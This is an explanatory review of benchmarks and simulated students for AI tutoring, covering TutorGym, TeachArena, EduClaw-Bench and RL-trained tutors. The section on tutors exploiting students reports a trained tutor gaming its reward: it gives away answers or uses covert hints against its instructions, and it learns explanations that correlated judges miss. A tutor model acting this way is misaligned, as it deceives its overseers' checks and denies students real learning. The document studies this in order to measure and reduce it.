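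OATutor is an open-source system in which most problems have a single step. A student who gets stuck can open a short series of hints and smaller steps.

OATutor supplies 82 percent of TutorGym's 223 domains, and its one-step problems have few intermediate states to test, so TutorGym is less suited to testing step-by-step work than one would expect from the total. Only the ten CTAT domains involve much choice about what to do next.

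### What the agent sees and does

At each step, TutorGym gives the agent a state object, which is a structured text description of everything on the tutor's screen. Suppose our equation had an interface with four boxes and a student had filled in the first. The state might contain this information:

| Element | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| equation | Label | 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 |
| line1 | Text box | 3(2x + 4) = 18 |
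| line2 | Text box | Empty |
| line3 | Text box | Empty |
| line4 | Text box | Empty |
| done | Button | Not pressed |

The agent replies with the element to act on, the type of action, and the input. Weitekamp and colleagues call this a selection-action-input triple, or SAI. To write the next line, the agent could return ("line2", "UpdateTextField", "2x + 4 = 6").

This format makes marking easy because the tutor model can check each part. But an agent can do the algebra correctly and still fail by putting its answer in the wrong box. If it puts 2x + 4 = 6 in line3, the tutor will probably mark the action wrong. A person looking at the screen would rarely make that mistake, but a language model usually receives only the names of the boxes, although TutorGym can also send it a picture of the screen.

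### One step through the loop

A program called the Trainer runs the lesson. It passes the state to the agent, has the tutor check the agent's action, and gives the agent the result. Here is how it might handle the second line of our equation:

| Function | What happens |
|---|---|
| act | The agent returns ("line2", "UpdateTextField", "6x + 4 = 18") |
| check | The tutor marks the action wrong, for a reward of -1 |
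| train | The agent receives the state, its action and the reward |
| act | The agent tries ("line2", "UpdateTextField", "6x + 12 = 18") |
| check | The tutor marks the action right, for a reward of 1 |
| train | The agent receives the state, its new action and the reward |
| apply | The tutor enters the line in the box, which produces the next state |

If the agent has no action to propose, it can return nothing. The Trainer then requests a demonstration from the tutor, a correct next action that serves the same purpose as a bottom-out hint. The agent receives it as a worked example with a reward of 1. A researcher can also have the Trainer demonstrate a step after a set number of wrong attempts, so the agent can't repeat the same mistake forever.

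The loop is interactive because the agent's actions affect what it sees next. An agent that chooses 6x + 12 = 18 has to solve a different equation from one that chooses 2x + 4 = 6. But the system never applies wrong actions to the problem. An agent that writes 6x + 4 = 18 gets feedback and returns to the same state, so it can't go on to 6x = 14 or finish with x = 7/3. It can fail repeatedly at one step without making the next one harder, so its errors don't accumulate as they would if it worked alone.

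The Trainer can save every attempt in the format of DataShop, a repository of student data. Researchers can then draw learning curves for agents with the same tools they use for people.

### Turning a tutor into an answer key

To test an agent as a tutor, researchers need a collection of states, each with correct and incorrect next actions. TutorGym automatically builds this collection, called a completeness profile.

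For every state in the profile, the program queries the tutor model for all acceptable next actions. Our equation's graph has six unsolved states and seven correct actions in total, because the student can either divide by 3 or multiply out the bracket after the first line. If the records contained a student who wrote 6x + 4 = 18 at that point, the profile would also include it as a wrong action.

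A perfect agent would accept all seven correct actions, reject the wrong one, and produce at least one correct action for each of the six states. The evaluator therefore gets 14 results from one equation, while a final-answer benchmark would get one.

TutorGym can find states by sampling different paths through a problem or by replaying records of students' work. Replaying records ensures that the profile contains situations and mistakes that really occurred. Sampling lets researchers test a tutor even when they have no student data for it.

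The profile covers two parts of a tutor model's work: judging a step and demonstrating the next one. An agent could do both perfectly and still write confusing hints or choose unsuitable problems. Weitekamp and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the tutors' existing hints to evaluate automatic hint writers, but did not test this.

### Language models as tutors

Weitekamp and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v2.5. For each state, they asked the model either to produce a correct action or to judge an action with a yes or no. The prompts explained the format with examples, and those for CTAT also described how each type of problem worked.

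The profiles for Apprentice Tutors came from the student records. For CTAT, the researchers sampled paths through all the available problems, and for OATutor they used five problems from each domain. They then added wrong actions generated by DeepSeek-v2.5 to every profile.

The table gives the results in percent. I calculated balanced accuracy from the published figures as the average of the two columns before it.

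| Platform and model | Correct actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected | Balanced accuracy | Next step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTAT: Sonnet 3.5 | 61.9 | 36.2 | 49.1 | 56.5 |
| CTAT: Haiku 3.5 | 81.1 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 36.5 |
| CTAT: GPT-4o | 28.1 | 42.6 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| CTAT: DeepSeek-v2.5 | 60.0 | 30.8 | 45.4 | 39.3 |
| Apprentice: Sonnet 3.5 | 86.5 | 46.6 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
| Apprentice: Haiku 3.5 | 88.4 | 22.3 | 55.4 | 49.7 |
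| Apprentice: GPT-4o | 74.6 | 49.8 | 62.2 | 70.8 |
| Apprentice: DeepSeek-v2.5 | 82.0 | 48.9 | 65.5 | 58.4 |
| OATutor: Sonnet 3.5 | 79.6 | 38.9 | 59.2 | 52.1 |
| OATutor: Haiku 3.5 | 92.4 | 10.8 | 51.6 | 36.6 |
| OATutor: GPT-4o | 71.2 | 38.7 | 54.9 | 51.1 |
| OATutor: DeepSeek-v2.5 | 90.9 | 17.2 | 54.0 | 43.9 |

No model rejected more than half of the wrong actions on any platform. Next-step accuracy ranged from 36.5 to 70.8 percent. The paper's abstract gives a range of about 52 to 70 percent, which matches the results of the best model on each platform.

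Even the best of these scores is low for a tutor. If GPT-4o's errors on Apprentice Tutors were independent, it would demonstrate four steps in a row correctly only 25 percent of the time. Yet the same model solved 97.3 percent of the college algebra problems in Gupta and colleagues' study. The two tests used different material, but I suspect much of the gap comes from the model having to put the right content in the right box.

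### Why balanced accuracy matters

Haiku 3.5 approved nearly every action on OATutor, including most of the wrong ones. It accepted 92.4 percent of correct actions, the highest score in the table, and rejected 10.8 percent of wrong actions, the lowest.

A single accuracy figure could hide this. With the same judgement, Haiku would score 84 percent on a test in which nine in ten actions were correct and 19 percent on a test in which only one in ten were.

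Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by giving both kinds of action equal weight, however many there are of each:

Balanced accuracy = (share of correct actions accepted + share of wrong actions rejected) / 2

A program that always answers yes, or always answers no, scores 50 percent, and one that flips a coin averages 50 percent. Haiku's 51.6 percent on OATutor is barely better.

Balanced accuracy also changes how we should read the paper's main finding, that no model beat chance at labelling wrong actions. Chance here means 50 percent, but most of the models accepted far more than half of the actions they saw, and that alone lowers their scores on wrong actions. On Apprentice Tutors, Sonnet rejected 46.6 percent of wrong actions, which is below chance, but only 13.5 percent of correct ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

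That is still not good enough for a student. Suppose 80 percent of a student's lines are right. At Haiku's rates on OATutor, a line it approved would have an 80.6 percent chance of being right, so the approval would give the student almost no new information. At Sonnet's rates on Apprentice Tutors, that chance would rise to 86.6 percent, but 54 percent of the lines Sonnet rejected would also be right.

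GPT-4o did worse than chance on CTAT, accepting 28.1 percent of correct actions and 57.4 percent of wrong ones. A model that simply didn't understand the tutors should score close to 50 percent, so something seems to have made the wrong actions look better than the correct ones. Perhaps the wrong actions looked natural because a language model wrote them, while some correct ones involved unfamiliar parts of the interface.

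Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it gives equal weight to false approvals and false rejections. A model that accepts 90 percent of correct actions and rejects 40 percent of wrong ones gets the same score as a model with those figures reversed. The first would let students leave a topic too early and the second would make them repeat work they had already mastered, so a designer needs to see both rates.

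### Problems with the answer key

The wrong actions are the weakest part of this test. Weitekamp and colleagues could not obtain public student data for CTAT and OATutor, so DeepSeek generated every wrong action for those platforms. These generated errors may differ from the mistakes students make. A student who writes 6x + 4 = 18 has misunderstood the bracket, whereas a model might change a number at random or choose the wrong box. The researchers don't report having a person check the generated errors.

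DeepSeek was also one of the models they tested. Its score for rejecting wrong actions was 18 points lower on CTAT than on Apprentice Tutors, and 32 points lower on OATutor. No other model's score fell by more than 12 points on either platform. We would expect this if DeepSeek had particular trouble spotting its own errors, although the platforms also differ in other ways.

The test also treats the tutoring system as always right, so a model can lose marks for accepting a good step that the system's designers didn't anticipate. The risk is probably greatest for problems that students can solve in many ways. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by asking teachers to review a sample of the disagreements between the model and the system.

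The yes-or-no format may also have lowered the models' accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model did much worse at word problems when it gave only the answer, and judging a line of algebra also takes working out. Letting the model solve the step first and then compare its work with the student's might give better results.

The CTAT problems can be solved in many ways but come with no student data, and the student data from Apprentice Tutors cover problems with almost no choice of path. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a language model would judge a real student's unusual but valid approach, which is where a designer might most want its help.

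### Language models as students

In the second experiment, Weitekamp and colleagues ran Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o as students in the training loop. They used all 30 Apprentice Tutor domains and compared the models with 192 people who had used the same tutors.

Whenever the tutor marked an action, the program added the state, the action and the mark to the model's next prompt. If a model had just put a line in the wrong box, for example, its next prompt would include a record of that mistake. Researchers call this in-context learning. Neither model's parameters changed during the lessons.

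The researchers limited the prompt to 50,000 characters, enough for about 20 to 30 states and the actions tried in them. When the prompt was full, they removed the oldest examples. The models finished one domain before starting the next, so the prompt usually still contained their earlier work on the same type of problem.

Each model completed about 3 to 10 problems per domain, and the researchers ran the process five times with each model. They plotted the error rate on the first attempt at each skill and averaged the curves over all skills and domains. The models' curves looked much like the human one, and the paper's abstract calls them "remarkably human-like".

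That description is based on comparing the curves by eye, without a numerical measure of how closely they matched. An average can also hide large differences. If people make errors on 50 percent of attempts at one skill and 10 percent at another, and a model does the reverse, both have an average error rate of 30 percent.

The researchers treated each element of the interface as one skill, which makes such differences hard to find. In our four-box example, dividing by 3 and multiplying out the bracket would both count as practice of "line2", even though they are different skills. A student might appear to improve at "line2" after switching to the method they already knew.

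The human curve is also less certain at its right-hand end, where the results in some domains may come from only five of the 192 participants. The researchers set the number of problems in each domain to the largest number that at least five people had solved, and the people who kept going that long may not be typical.

### Were the models learning mathematics?

Weitekamp and colleagues doubt that this was learning in the usual sense. The models had already been trained on more mathematics problems than a person solves in a lifetime, and they did not retain the examples once the prompt was gone. The researchers suspect that the examples mainly showed the models where to enter answers and in what order.

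If they are right, the curves could look alike for different reasons. A person might get better at the second line because they have learned to multiply every term in a bracket. A model might get better because it has discovered that the second line goes in the second box. (People also have to get used to a new interface, but they can see the screen.)

The researchers could check this by first giving the model a few completed examples from a tutor with the same layout but different mathematics. If its error rate on the first real problem dropped to the level it had previously reached after several, the earlier improvement probably came from learning the interface. They could also compare the content of the model's errors with that of human students' errors. A simulated student that never writes anything like 6x + 4 = 18 isn't making the kinds of mistakes people make, even if its error rate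 is the same.

More recent work gives some reason to doubt that language models naturally perform like students. *EvalConvoLearn* (Moreau-Pernet, 2026) tested two simulated learners based on GPT-4.1-mini in tutoring conversations. Both solved about 90 percent of the problems, 56 percentage points more than the real students did. The simulated learners had no interface boxes to deal with, so their high scores fit the idea that the interface caused many of the errors in TutorGym. This support is weak, because the model and problems were different and the test covered only three skills. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) also found that language models playing chemistry novices consistently overestimated how well learners would do.

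The student experiment suggests that a better prompt could improve the next-step scores in the table. The tutor test gave the models general examples of the action format but no record of earlier work in the same tutor. If such records help a model playing a student find the next step, they may help a model playing a tutor too. We can't tell from the experiment whether these records would also help a model reject wrong steps.

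### Reinforcement learning in the same tutors

TutorGym also works with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Many such agents are neural networks that need inputs and outputs of a fixed size. TutorGym's `RL_Wrapper` therefore converts each state into a list of ones and zeros and gives each possible action a number. For example, one position in the list might be 1 when `line2` is empty and 0 otherwise.

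This is hard because tutors allow so many actions. An early version of TutorGym from 2021 had a fraction tutor with eight fields and 450 possible numbers for each, or 3,600 combinations of field and number, while an Atari controller has only a handful of buttons. Our equation would allow even more actions, since a student can type almost anything into a box.

In *Learning Expert Models for Educationally Relevant Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, MacLellan and Gupta used that version to test proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method. One PPO agent chose a field and a number to put in it. The other chose a field, an operation such as addition, and the values to use. They compared both agents with the Apprentice Learner, a simulated student that learns rules from examples and feedback. The table shows how many times each agent had to practise a skill before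 mastering it.

| Agent | Fractions | Multi-column addition |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice Learner | 10 | 125 |
| PPO, choosing numbers | Over 10,000, on an easier version | Over 10,000 |
| PPO, choosing operations | 3,000 | Not mastered after 10,000 |

MacLellan and Gupta conclude that the Apprentice Learner needed thousands of times less practice than PPO. Their own figures suggest a smaller but still very large advantage, at least 300 times for fractions and at least 80 times for addition. The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the Apprentice Learner could ask for worked examples and PPO could not use them.

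They also had to decide how much the agents should care about later rewards. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards like this:

Total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current action, r₂ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MacLellan and Gupta set γ to 0, so only the tutor's response to the current action mattered. This is reasonable when the tutor marks every step immediately. It also removes an incentive to take unnecessary steps. If every accepted step earns a point, an agent that maximizes its total reward could earn more by taking a longer route to the answer.

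PPO needs so much practice that the wrapper is practical only with tutors that can generate new problems at random. A tutor with a few dozen problems would run out long before the agent had learned anything general. The need for so much practice also makes reinforcement learning a poor model of a human student, who might get ten problems on a topic before the class moves on.

### No rerun with current models

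All four language models in the tutor test date from 2024. Models available in late 2026 are far stronger, so the scores are no longer a good guide to how a current model would perform.

Nobody appears to have published a later version of TutorGym or a rerun of either experiment with 2026 models. As of March 2026, the *Publications* list of the Teachable AI Lab, the Georgia Tech group that built TutorGym, showed only the 2021 and 2025 papers. Weitekamp and MacLellan, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, have continued to work on simulated students. In *SMTB* (2026), they describe faster software for finding analogies, which they developed partly to help simulated students learn from a dozen or fewer practice problems.

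Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a rerun, since the original experiments took a little over $730 in OpenAI and Anthropic fees and DeepSeek ran on the lab's own computers. A rerun would be particularly useful if it kept the original profiles and added a set of real student errors for CTAT, because researchers could then separate improvements in the models from the effect of better test material.

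### The tutor test is still a fixed test

TutorGym runs working tutors, but only its student experiment used the interactive loop. Its test of language models as tutors is a static benchmark, because every model evaluates the same actions in the same states. The profiles still cover many more situations than a set of final answers does.

The low scores for judging steps therefore don't measure what would happen in a lesson after a language model approved 6x + 4 = 18. To find out, researchers would have to replace the tutor's `check` function with the model's judgement and let a student respond.

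An evaluator could not easily use the original tutor as the answer key for the rest of that lesson. In a CTAT tutor, the graph for our equation has no state after 6x + 4 = 18 because the tutor never lets a student continue from there. The evaluator would need another way to judge the agent's later actions. The evaluation would also need a student, real or simulated, who could be misled by a false approval.

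## Simulated students as test partners

Researchers can use a simulated student to test a tutor without risking a real student's learning. If the tutor wrongly approves a line such as 6x + 4 = 18, they can return to the line before the mistake and try a different hint. They can also repeat the lesson a thousand times. These tests are useful only if the simulated student responds to tutoring much as real students do, and recent comparisons have found large differences between the two.

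### Programs that learn and models that play a part

SimStudent (2007) and the Apprentice Learner (2016) start without the skill a tutor is teaching and learn rules for it from examples and feedback.

Suppose a tutor demonstrates the step from 2x + 4 = 6 to 2x = 2. Roughly, the program searches for a way to produce the new right-hand side from the numbers on the screen. Subtracting 4 from 6 works, but so does copying the 2 in front of x. If the program copies the 2, it will later turn 3x + 5 = 11 into 3x = 3. The tutor marks that line wrong, and the program searches for a rule that fits both equations, such as subtracting the constant on the left from the constant on the right.

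The program's mistakes come from incomplete learning, so approving a wrong answer can leave it with a faulty rule. If the tutor had accepted 3x = 3, the program would have kept the copying rule. This makes it useful for testing what a structured tutor controls, such as marking accuracy or problem order. Simulated students of this kind exposed the fault in deep knowledge tracing. Weitekamp and colleagues built TutorGym partly so that researchers could compare the mistakes of such agents with those of real students.

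Older simulated learners usually can't use a hint like "Look at what the 3 is multiplying", and they don't get bored or beg for the answer. In *To Align Long, Plan Short*, Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that these learners are easy to interpret and control, but typically have too few states or parameters to capture the richness of real behaviour.

A language model playing a student can read any hint and reply in words. But it can already do algebra, so when it writes 6x + 12 = 18 after a hint, the hint may have taught it nothing. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the validity of these simulations depends on specifying what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes, so fluent dialogue alone does not make them valid.

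A simulated student like the Apprentice Learner is therefore better for testing whether mixed practice teaches more than a page of bracket problems, while a language model is the more natural choice for testing whether a tutor gives in when a student keeps demanding the answer.

### Comparing simulated replies with real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee et al., 2026) tested how well language models imitate real students. The researchers used about 1,900 online chats from Eedi, a mathematics learning platform, in which trained human tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice problems. A model read a conversation up to the tutor's latest message and wrote the student's next reply. The researchers compared this with the student's actual reply, using 382 conversations held out of training.

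They tried several ways of prompting a model to act as a student. The simplest gave GPT-4.1 a few guidelines about student behaviour. Other versions added a personality profile or an example conversation, and one used GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers. To estimate the best that prompting could do, they also gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the student's behaviour in the conversation it had to imitate.

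The alternative was fine-tuning, in which the team trained two small Llama models further on real student replies. Preference training then taught the models to favour replies that scored higher on the study's own metrics. The table shows the main results on all seven metrics, as scores out of 100.

| What the metric compares | GPT-4.1, simple prompt | GPT-5 mini, reasoning | GPT-4.1, given a summary | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 8B, with preference training |
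|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of turn, such as giving an answer or seeking information | 50.0 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Whether the reply is correct | 59.3 | 58.7 | 67.6 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| The specific error, when the student made one | 2.2 | 0.9 | 18.7 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Estimated change in the student's mastery | 80.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Meaning of the text | 54.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
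| Overlap in wording | 16.5 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| How well the reply leads to the tutor's real next message | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot with the type of turn and the language. An 8-billion-parameter model with preference training matched the student's type of turn 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Even the summary barely helped GPT-4.1 on this measure.

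The prompted models did slightly better at matching whether a real student's reply was correct, but mainly because they usually answered correctly, as the students did. They gave correct answers and sought information too often. The fine-tuned models came much closer to the students' mix of right and wrong answers.

No method was good at reproducing a student's actual error. The best score without the summary was 8.2 percent, from the smaller fine-tuned Llama. But a realistic simulator could also score low. Suppose students at some point in a conversation go wrong 40 percent of the time and are equally likely to make any of four errors. A simulator with the same error rates would match a given student's error only 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 percent of the time. The low scores show that the models can't predict an individual's next mistake. The excess of correct answers is better evidence that prompted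 models make too few mistakes.

The mastery scores look high partly because of how the metric works. A separate model estimates how much each reply changes the student's mastery of each skill, and the researchers sort these changes into five groups of equal size. They score a simulated reply by how close its group is to the real reply's group. Choosing groups at random would score about 60, and always choosing the middle one would score about 70. The estimates for the real and simulated replies also draw on the same earlier conversation, which makes them more alike.

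Three people with experience in teaching or tutoring mathematics checked a sample of 190 turns. They rated the Llama model with preference training above GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt on both type of turn (79 percent to 61 percent) and style. The human check matters because preference training had rewarded the model for scoring well on the automatic metrics, which can raise scores without making replies more realistic. The evaluators generally agreed with those metrics.

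The remaining differences are easy to see in the conversations. Real students wrote about four words per turn, while GPT-4.1 with an example conversation wrote about eleven and the best Llama model just over two. When one tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini thanked the tutor and named the option it would enter, in a properly punctuated sentence. The fine-tuned models sounded more like students in general, but were no better at reproducing the differences between individual students. Some real students were terse, some talkative and some constantly helpless, while each model's replies were much the same whichever student it was simulating.

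This test was static because the real conversation resumed after every simulated reply. A model that answered too well never continued from its own answer, so the test could not measure how such errors would add up over a whole lesson.

### Behaviour, knowledge and response to help

Adak and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a simulated student should resemble a real one:

- Behaviour: it makes similar errors, asks for help in similar situations and takes similar kinds of turn.
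- Knowledge state: its performance fits the ability and history it is supposed to have. If Bayesian knowledge tracing puts a student's mastery of brackets at 0.15, the example values from earlier imply that the simulated version should get about 30 percent of its next bracket steps right.
- Response to help: what it does next changes as a real student's would when the tutor acts differently.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Learner Behavior to Reusable Skills for Effective and Efficient Learner Simulation* that two learners with similar knowledge may still use different strategies, make different errors and give up at different points. A simulated student with the right mastery estimate may therefore be a poor copy of the learner it represents.

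How a simulated student responds to help matters most for testing tutors, and it is also the hardest behavior to check. Records show what a real student did after receiving a hint, but not what the same student would have done after a different one.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both behaviour and response to help. They trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. Each person had left few records, so they first trained a base model on many people's records and then specialised it to each person.

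For chess, the behaviour score is the proportion of positions in which the simulator plays the same move as the person. The response score uses positions where the person made a bad move. The simulator is given the position, the bad move and a tutor's explanation, and scores a point if it then plays the move the tutor was steering toward.

| Simulator | Matches the player's move | Reaches the tutor's target |
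|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, a predictor of human chess moves | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Maia2 can't read explanations, so its score of 0.27 is roughly that of a simulator that ignores the tutor. GPT-5.4 follows the explanation fairly often, but its play is not much like the person's. This fits the results from Eedi and shows that prompting is weak with newer models too. StudentSim also beat GPT-5.4 on both measures in English and mathematics.

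However, the response score doesn't measure whether the simulator responds as the person would. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the explanations, no person had to respond to them, and the target was a chess engine's recommended move or the answer key. A simulator that always followed the tutor's advice would score a perfect 1, even if the player it represented ignored most advice. StudentSim's 0.91 shows that a tutor's words can change its behaviour, which a training partner needs, but not that the amount of change is realistic.

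EvalConvoLearn, the framework by Moreau-Pernet, instead runs a whole conversation and compares the outcome with real ones. A simulated learner starts with a certain level of mastery of each skill and talks to a tutor played by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tutor's prompt includes example messages from one human tutor to make its style more realistic. The framework allows seven turns, then compares how often simulated and real learners reached a solution, what kinds of errors they made, how many questions they asked and how much they wrote.

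The 56-point gap in solution rates mentioned earlier comes from this comparison. In this simulation, many students who needed more than seven turns of help would appear to need very little.

The tutor's style also affected the learners' success. When Moreau-Pernet removed the human examples from the tutor's prompt, the tutor's messages grew from 46 to 51 words on average. The gap between simulated and real solution rates widened by about 6 percentage points for one learner and 10 for the other, perhaps because the longer messages gave away more of the solution. A simulated student's apparent ability therefore depends on its tutor, so scores from different tutors aren't directly comparable.

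The experiment was small, with eight conversations per skill in each of three runs. Moreau-Pernet also had to assume that students who sought help with a skill had not mastered it but had mastered what came before it. These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but probably can't explain a difference as large as 56 points.

### Benchmarks with a simulated student

Despite these problems, researchers have begun to build large benchmarks around simulated students. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TeachArena, which has 354 tasks in three stages.

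The first stage is a static benchmark of 117 tasks in which a model judges evidence about learners. In one task, four learners each score 3 out of 10 on the same algebra session. One of them, Leo, has failed the same problem five times and doesn't revise his work after opening a hint, while another, Tom, has improved from 0 to 3 by correcting himself. The right decision is to step in for Leo and keep Tom's work at the same difficulty.

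The second stage has 100 tutoring conversations across 13 subjects, with Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, playing the learner. Each learner has a hidden profile that specifies their knowledge, misconception and attitude. A separate check rejects replies that contradict the profile before the tutor sees them. The scoring covers individual tutor messages, the tutor's strategy over the conversation, and what the learner can do that they couldn't do before. Repeating an explanation the tutor has just given does not count as learning.

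Grading the conversation can reveal faults in tutoring that checking the final answer would miss. In one conversation, a learner believes that a positive medical test means a 99 percent chance of having a disease. The disease affects 1 percent of people, and the test detects 99 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, there would be 99 true positives and 495 false ones, so the chance is 99/594, or one in six. With the tutor's help, the learner works this out and correctly repeats the method for a more common disease. The tutor still loses marks for explaining that most positive results are false instead of letting the learner draw that conclusion, and for never trying the idea in a new context.

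The third stage has 137 tasks in a simulated course-management system, where an agent might have to find a class's weak topics in old test results, revise the assigned slides and then notify students. The agent's actions change the system, but no student responds to its teaching.

The table shows scores out of 1 for some of the 17 models tested.

| Model | Judgement | Tutoring | Course management |
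|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.930 | 0.773 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.5-pro | 0.916 | 0.739 | 0.693 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.916 | 0.717 | 0.659 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.914 | 0.766 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.867 | 0.769 | 0.477 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.900 | 0.683 | 0.449 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.799 | 0.732 | 0.447 |

Models' rankings for judgement and tutoring were only weakly correlated (0.24). The team sees this as a gap between knowing what a teacher should do and doing it. That is plausible, but 16 of the 17 models scored between 0.717 and 0.773 on tutoring, so small random differences could also have reordered much of the list and weakened the correlation.

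The result for a learner who stays cooperative but keeps looking for shortcuts is more convincing. Of the six learner profiles, this one produced the lowest tutoring score for 15 of the 17 models, with an average of 0.702 compared with 0.757 for the other profiles. Models seem prone to giving in when a polite student wants the answer confirmed, which fits the answer-giving seen in real tutoring conversations.

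Checking each reply keeps the simulated learner consistent with its profile, but nobody has shown that it behaves like a real student. A real student looking for shortcuts might leave the conversation or paste the problem into another chatbot.

EduClaw-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Unggi Lee and colleagues, tests how an agent tutors a simulated learner over 30 days rather than in a single conversation. The agent has to remember the learner's progress, space out practice and keep to a strategy. According to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, the simulated learners draw on real knowledge-tracing data, and almost none of the tested combinations of model and agent software, which included GPT-5.5 and Qwen models, tutored strongly throughout. The newsletter gives no scores, so it is unclear how far performance fell or how the combinations ranked.

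A month-long test can assess planning that a short conversation can't, but it also gives the simulator's errors time to accumulate. Suppose real students have a 95 percent chance of retaining a skill from one day to the next without practice, while simulated students have a 97 percent chance. After 30 days, 21 percent of the real students would still have the skill, compared with 40 percent of the simulated ones. A tutor that never scheduled a review would look much better in the simulation than it would with real students.

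Language models can also gradually stop behaving like the student they are meant to simulate. Radmehr and colleagues addressed this in a physics game and a pharmacy simulation, where a session can last for dozens or hundreds of actions. Their simulator plans a series of actions, carries them out and then plans the next series. Judged against records of real students held out of training, this produced more realistic sessions than choosing each action separately. With only three real sessions for each type of student, the simulated sessions still resembled real ones but captured less of their variety. Neither environment included a tutor, so the study doesn't show how these simulated students would respond to help.

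### How a tutor can exploit its student

A flawed simulator does more harm when developers use it to train a tutor than when they use it only to test one. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is unrealistic.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured a simple version of this problem. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model as a mathematics tutor, with a Llama model as the student. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times. Language-model judges also checked whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving away the answer. The reward was

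Reward = share of the student's attempts that were correct - λ if any judge rejected the conversation

where λ is a penalty that the researchers choose.

Suppose a student succeeds every time if the tutor states the answer and half the time if it gives a hint. With no penalty, stating the answer earns 1 and the hint earns 0.5. With a penalty of λ = 0.75, stating the answer earns 0.25, so the hint is better. But this assumes that the judges catch every giveaway. If they miss half of them, stating the answer earns an average of 0.625 and is again the better choice.

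The table shows results on 500 new problems. Gain is the increase in the student's success rate, in percentage points, and leakage is the percentage of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
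| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. Tutors with low penalties also used less obvious shortcuts, such as asking "2+3=?" when the answer was 5, even though their instructions told them not to. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered student success by only 5 points. Above 0.5 the trend is uneven, with more leakage at 1.0 than at 0.75, so the exact penalty matters less than readers might conclude from the table.

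The gain doesn't measure learning, because the student model still had the conversation in its prompt when it attempted the problem and could copy an answer or follow the tutor's steps. A better test would remove the conversation and set a different problem that needs the same skill. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning requires a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned.

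The comparison with LearnLM may also be unfair. LearnLM leaked almost nothing but produced a gain of only 4.3 points, and the researchers think it may withhold too much. But unlike LearnLM, their own tutors had practised extensively with this Llama student. A small language model might also fail to benefit from a subtle hint that would help a person.

On MathTutorBench, where no Llama student takes part, the tutor's scaffolding score rose from 0.37 before training to 0.57 with λ at 1.25. This is some evidence that the tutor became better at withholding answers in general and did not just learn to exploit one student, but the score does not measure whether students learn more.

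### When the student and the judge are alike

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor, a Qwen model, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The judge gave four verdicts per conversation, two for each of two prompts, but all four came from one model and could share its errors. To guard against this, the researchers used Gemma, a Google model, to measure leakage in the final test.

A similar problem arises when the simulated student and the judge come from the same model family. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of failing to expose a bad explanation, the student because it answers correctly anyway and the judge because it approves the explanation. Both will fail 4 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they fail on the same explanations, in which case the second check adds nothing. During training, the tutor can learn to produce the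 bad explanations that both miss.

*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) describes a tutor that estimates students' motivation and mental load. Its simulated tests were circular in a more direct way, because the learners' true states came from the same family of formulae that the tutor used to estimate them. The tutor could therefore make accurate estimates even if the formulae did not describe any real student. The researchers acknowledge this and treat a later classroom trial as the first evidence of how well the estimates work with real students.

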